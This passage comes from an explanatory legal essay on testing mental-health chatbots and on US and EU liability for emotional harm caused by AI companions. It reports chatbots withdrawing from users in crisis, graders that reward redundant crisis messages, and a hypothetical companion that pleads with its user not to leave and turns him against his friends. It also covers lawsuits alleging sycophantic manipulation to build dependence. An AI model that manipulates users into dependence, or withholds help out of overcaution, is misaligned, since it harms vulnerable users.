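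Unnecessary caution can also hurt people in crisis. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) warn that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may make that person feel abandoned and discourage them from seeking help.

Graders can also encourage overcaution. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compares two automated checkers for mental health chatbots, which had false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% and 48.1%. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, one checker marked 55 as needing one. When researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. Training a chatbot on the first set of grades would teach it to repeat crisis resources it had already given.

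In *SAFE-Teen*, some models identified a risk but did not press for outside help because the teenager had already refused it, and the judge usually failed those replies. A clinician may be right that the chatbot should try again, but a teenager who has said no twice may close the app, and a test that ends after 20 exchanges won't measure that loss.

Crisis detectors have a further problem, because most users are not in crisis. In the invented example below, 1,500 of every million users are in crisis, and the detector catches 90% of them. The 1,500 figure is close to OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning.

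| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged users who are in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users therefore produces about seven false alarms for every correct one. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it would produce about 12 million false alarms a week. If a second check on flagged users kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 71% of the users still flagged would be in crisis, but the system would miss another 135 people in crisis per million users.

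The response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. A gentle question does little harm to a user who is fine, so a developer can have the chatbot ask one even if many flags are false alarms. Locking the account or calling the police requires much stronger evidence.

The developer should set limits for both kinds of error before it sees the results. It can count refusals in the harmless scenarios, crisis messages sent to users with no sign of risk, and conversations that users abandon right after a safety message. The last count needs care, because some of those users may have left to call a hotline. Suppose an update cuts missed crises from 5% to 4% but raises unwanted hotline messages from 1% to 3% of ordinary users. In the same million users, 15 more people in crisis get a proper response and about 20,000 others get a message they don't need. That may be worth it, but a manager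 who sees only the crisis score would not take the unwanted messages into account.

### Testing after release

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.5 Instant without the product's other safeguards and kept monitoring after launch. Testing the model alone can reveal weaknesses that a filter would hide, but people use the whole product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between the API and the chat interface in 56 conversations with two versions of ChatGPT. Developers should therefore repeat their tests on the finished app, and again whenever they change the model, memory or system prompt.

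After release, a team that reads only flagged conversations will never learn what the detector misses. In the example above, it misses 150 people in every million. Reviewers who read the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would find only one or two of those people, and would read thousands of harmless private conversations to do so. Concentrating on complaints, very long sessions and weak warning signs is more efficient and less intrusive, but a small random sample is still necessary to find problems nobody expected.

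### What a test record says about reasonable care

A good test record is evidence that the company looked for foreseeable dangers, including gradual distress, and acted on what it found. The record is more convincing if the company set its pass marks before testing and kept the failed results, even though those results also show what it knew. A record of false alarms also helps the company explain why it rejected a stricter safeguard.

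The record cannot prove that a particular user was safe. Even if the chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, it could still fail 1,200 people a week, and a claimant could be one of them. It also cannot prove that the pass mark was high enough, and the company and the claimant would cite different results to a jury on that point. In the Oxford study, GPT-5.5 offered at least gentle support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, which the company would cite, but met the support workers' standard in 3%.

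Public benchmarks are weak evidence on their own. Bentley and colleagues say nobody should treat VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. Because it uses a fixed set of 100 simulated people, a developer could train its chatbot to do well with them. Private scenarios that the training team has never seen are stronger evidence.

Replaying a claimant's chat history could help with causation. Experts could give the model the same messages with and without a missing safeguard and compare the replies. But when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on real histories, it behaved better than the chatbots had in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. Some improvement was likely because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations, but the reruns also lacked the original system prompts and stored memories. A developer that wants to rely on a replay, or respond to one,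 has to preserve the exact model version, instructions and memory the user had at the time.

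## Comparing emotional distress law with other sources of duty

A developer's test records could become evidence under several other laws, but those laws do not protect the same people. Paul, an invented user, is 45, lives alone and pays $15 a month for a romantic companion chatbot that he has always known is software. He talks to it for about two hours every evening. When he says goodbye, it pleads with him to stay, and when he mentions his friends, it questions whether they care about him. After a year he has stopped seeing them, and a doctor diagnoses depression. He has never been suicidal or physically hurt.

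Emotional distress law offers Paul little help. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar user, whose companion isolates him and causes depression or anxiety, and conclude that his only viable tort claim would be, in effect, IIED. Their conclusion is about right for Florida, where the impact rule would probably defeat a negligence claim, but too pessimistic for California and D.C., where Paul could argue that the developer had a special relationship with him.

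### The case for product liability

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argues that product liability is the better tool. Gordon-Tapiero writes that companies profit when people keep talking and share more data, so they design companions that foster dependence, and the most vulnerable users suffer most. A companion built to maximise engagement in this way could have a defective design, and a company that knows its companion harms vulnerable users should at least warn them.

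She expects courts to work out the standards case by case while people keep benefiting from companion chatbots. AlphaGalileo's *Addictive by Design*, a press summary of her article, says that lawsuits also bring out information lawmakers can use later, and that the safety features companies have voluntarily introduced after being sued are often inadequate.

Paul's complaint about the design fits her argument well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that strict liability for a design or a warning, despite its name, now works much like negligence, because the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning. Paul could point to Flourish as an alternative design, since the wellbeing app never used manipulative goodbyes when researchers tested it.

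Paul's complaint about missing warnings is weaker. Knox and colleagues note that makers of video games, fast food and social media have mostly defeated such suits, sometimes by arguing that the risk was obvious or that the claimant's own tendencies caused the harm. Gamblers rarely win when they sue casinos for exploiting an addiction. The app's developer would argue that Paul was lonely before he downloaded it.

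The bigger obstacle is the kind of harm Paul suffered. Most states based their strict liability rules on § 402A of the second Restatement, which covers "physical harm" to people or their property. Dependence and worsening depression, which are central to Gordon-Tapiero's argument, often involve no such harm. If Paul pleads negligent design instead, he again faces the limits on NIED. Product liability therefore works better for the families of users who died than for people like Paul.

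Courts could extend product liability beyond physical harm. *ChatGPT will see you now*, a trial lawyers' article in Advocate Magazine, argues that product suits should cover aggravated depression, anxiety and addiction as well as suicide and hospitalisation. The limit to physical harm made sense for ladders and lawnmowers, but a companion chatbot affects the mind, so the limit excludes the psychological harm its design is most likely to cause. However, dating apps and sad films also leave some people miserable, and a jury would struggle to tell which cases of depression a product caused. Courts could require a diagnosed disorder to exclude ordinary unhappiness, but causation would still be hard to prove.

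Courts have already shifted somewhat on the related question of whether algorithms are products. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, writes that judges used to dismiss claims over algorithms early and resisted treating algorithms as products, but that recent decisions mark a turning point. The *Garcia* ruling on design defects in Character.AI is one example. But a judge who accepts that an app is a product still has to decide whether product law covers depression.

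### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Consumer protection statutes ban unfair and deceptive business practices. A state attorney general can enforce them without proving that any particular person suffered distress, which avoids most of the difficulties in Paul's case.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false and dangerous information, encouraged suicide and kept children hooked. It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI collects their data without parental consent. Four counts rely on the state's consumer protection statute, and others allege negligence and gross negligence.

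A practice is deceptive under that statute if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is much easier to prove than recklessness. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

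Florida's allegations are stronger when they concern a specific assurance to parents, which a court can compare with the company's own test results. The allegation that ChatGPT's use of first-person pronouns is deceptive is weaker, because few adults would think a program was human merely because it wrote "I". The negligence count alleges that ChatGPT caused "mental and emotional harm" in Florida, so the state will have to explain why it can recover for distress when the impact rule would stop many of the distressed people from recovering themselves.

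On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users and build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

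Most of the injuries in these complaints are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. The states don't need physical injuries to win, but presumably expect them to persuade judges and juries. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the courts had not yet considered the claims in any of the nine suits as of mid-October, so there was no ruling from which to judge their strength.

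A social media case suggests that the approach can work. New Mexico's attorney general won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The report also describes a suit by Pennsylvania's medical board against Character.AI's developer over a chatbot named Emilie that claimed to be a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A licensing board can act on such a claim even if nobody was hurt.

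None of this directly compensates Paul for his depression. Florida's consumer statute excludes personal injury claims, so if he lived there and could prove deception, he might recover only his $180 in subscription fees. The state could still win an order changing how the companion behaved, which would help later users.

### What the companion chatbot statutes require

California was the second state, after New York, to regulate companion chatbots by statute. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some customer service bots, video game characters and smart speakers. The company that makes the chatbot available, which the statute calls the operator, must:

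- tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
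- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. California's unfair competition law uses the same phrase but also requires lost money or property. Because SB 243 does not, a claimant can argue that distress alone is enough. It is also unclear what counts as one violation. If an operator failed to show a 14-year-old the required reminder on 200 evenings, the minimum could be $200,000 or $1,000, depending on whether each evening counts separately.

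New York's earlier law applies to fewer products. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that does only two of these things may fall outside the definition. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The enforcement provision, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025), lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day but does not mention suits by users.

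Oregon and Washington passed the next two West Coast laws in March 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, compares them with California's.

| | California SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start, though once a day is enough, and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it was human | At the start and every three hours |
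| Extra notices for minors | Every three hours, if the operator knows the user is a minor | None | Every three hours, if the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | At the start and every hour, if the operator knows or the chatbot is aimed at minors |
| Suicidal thoughts | Prevent harmful content and refer to help | Detect and refer to help | Also step in further if the user keeps expressing them | Also cover eating disorders |
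| Who can sue | Injured people | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general and injured people |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Fixed minimum damages available | Actual damages, with a possible increase subject to a $25,000 cap |

Sources disagree about the last row. Gluck's overview lists fixed damages for California and Washington, but IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* attributes them to Oregon. IAPP's version better matches Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, which describes Washington's remedy as actual damages that a judge can increase up to threefold. Washington enforces its law through a consumer protection statute that limits private suits to people injured in their "business or property", so a user who suffered only distress would have trouble suing there.

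The main group includes eight other state laws. Hawaii's is already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island start in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states in all. JCOTS counts 16 states with chatbot laws, presumably because it includes laws that aren't limited to companions. Congress could still change these requirements. As of August 2026, the House had passed a bill with similar duties towards minors, and another bill would block state laws on the same subjects.

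The newest laws give children more protection. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). SB 243 had covered only users whom the operator knew to be minors, which gave operators a reason not to ask users their age. In October New York banned twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, and companies must offer a way to prove age without a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

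These statutes do almost nothing for Paul. He knows the companion is software, he has never expressed suicidal thoughts, and his two-hour sessions end before the three-hour reminder. The rules against manipulative design mostly protect minors. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have suited his situation much better. According to JCOTS, it would have required large operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk, and let injured people sue. The legislature sent it to JCOTS for study instead of passing it.

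### When breaking a statute proves negligence

In many states, a claimant can use the defendant's violation of a statute to prove negligence. Section 14 of the third Restatement sets two main conditions. The legislature must have meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect a group that includes the claimant. The defendant can still avoid a finding of negligence on this basis if it has a recognised excuse.

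Suppose a woman in New York tells a companion chatbot that she is planning suicide, the operator has no system for detecting such messages, and she injures herself. She should satisfy both conditions, because New York's law exists to direct people like her to help. The operator could object that only the attorney general can enforce that law, but she would be suing for negligence, with the statute as the standard of care, rather than under the statute itself. She would still have to show that a referral would probably have made a difference.

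States differ in how much weight they give a statutory violation. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence, which an operator can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In Washington, a jury can consider most statutory violations as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive proof.

This rule helps less with stand-alone emotional harm. Violating a statute shows that the operator was careless, but it does not show that the state compensates people for carelessly caused distress. A Florida claimant who proved a violation would probably still face the impact rule. The harm must also be of the type the statute addresses. If Paul's operator had no suicide protocol, Paul could not easily use that failure to recover for a year of isolation, because a protocol would not have prevented the isolation.

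An operator that shows every notice SB 243 requires can still face a claim for IIED or negligence, because the statute's duties are in addition to those under other laws. The notices would help the operator show that it took some care.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets people recover without proving fault for damage caused by a defective product, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Paul's diagnosed depression could qualify if he lived in the EU, but loneliness without a diagnosis probably would not.

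The directive expressly defines software as a product, and its introductory recitals include AI systems and software used over the internet. OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service would therefore help little against a claim under the directive. However, the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a harmful reply is information, which would revive the dispute over design and content in *Garcia*. Paul should therefore base his complaint on the companion's repeated resistance to goodbyes rather than on one cruel sentence.

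Paul would also have some help with proof. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once Paul shows that it is likely. The company can rebut the presumption, most obviously by pointing to Paul's earlier loneliness.

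The directive covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and EU countries have until then to write it into national law. A companion chatbot already on sale by then stays under the older rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Because developers release new models often, many companions will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

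### Five questions about each source of duty

| Question | Emotional distress law | US product liability | Consumer protection law | Companion chatbot statutes | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What harm counts? | Severe distress for IIED; serious distress within strict limits for NIED | Mainly physical injury and property damage | Deception or unfair treatment; private claimants often need a financial loss | Depends on the state; California requires "injury in fact" | Death, physical injury, diagnosed psychological harm, and damage to property or data |
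| Who can enforce it? | The person harmed, sometimes relatives | The person harmed or the family | Attorneys general, and often consumers | Attorneys general, injured people or both | The person harmed |
| How specific is the duty? | Very vague | Fairly vague, though a safer design gives a comparison | Clear for false claims, vague for unfairness | Precise for notices, less so for "reasonable efforts" | Vague: the safety people are entitled to expect |
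| When does the developer know it? | Often only after a court rules | Partly from earlier cases | Before it advertises, for false claims | Before launch | The general rule before launch, the details from later cases |
| What evidence is needed? | Chat logs and proof of distress, plus state of mind for IIED | A safer design or missing warning, and causation | What the company claimed and what was true | A missing notice or protocol, plus an injury in private suits | A defect, a diagnosis and a causal link, with possible presumptions |

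Proving causation is a serious problem for anyone who seeks compensation. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although it thought the risks justified legislation. By contrast, a regulator can check whether an app displays a notice by opening the app.

But the duties that are easiest to check are often the least protective. Paul's operator could comply with every notice rule while the companion kept pleading with him each night. A rule requiring companions to accept an ordinary goodbye would be almost as easy to test and would address what happened to him.

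### Whether emotional distress law is still needed

Emotional distress law covers conduct that no legislature foresaw. SB 243 responds to the concern that users might mistake a chatbot for a person, but Paul never made that mistake. It has no rule for a companion that invents a rescue service, or for one that turns a user against his friends. If a developer knowingly let a companion torment a grieving widow, she could sue under emotional distress law without a statute specific to her situation and without waiting for an attorney general to act. JCOTS notes that attorney general offices are often short of resources and have many other consumer problems to handle.

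Emotional distress law is also harder for companies to design around because it is broad. An operator can avoid a statutory duty by keeping sessions just under three hours or by removing a feature that makes its product a companion under the statute, but neither change makes outrageous conduct acceptable.

The strongest argument against relying on this law is that it comes late, varies by state and covers only extreme conduct. Paul has to become ill before he can sue, and the case may then take years or end in a settlement that gives other developers no guidance. The same conversations and diagnosis might support an arguable claim in D.C. and almost none in Florida. In most states, a company could make thousands of users a little more isolated without doing anything outrageous to any of them.

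These are good reasons to pass better statutes but not to abolish the tort. A legislature can write rules for the ordinary, predictable problems, including dependence among adults, and leave judges to deal with the rare company that uses its product cruelly in a way nobody had thought to ban.
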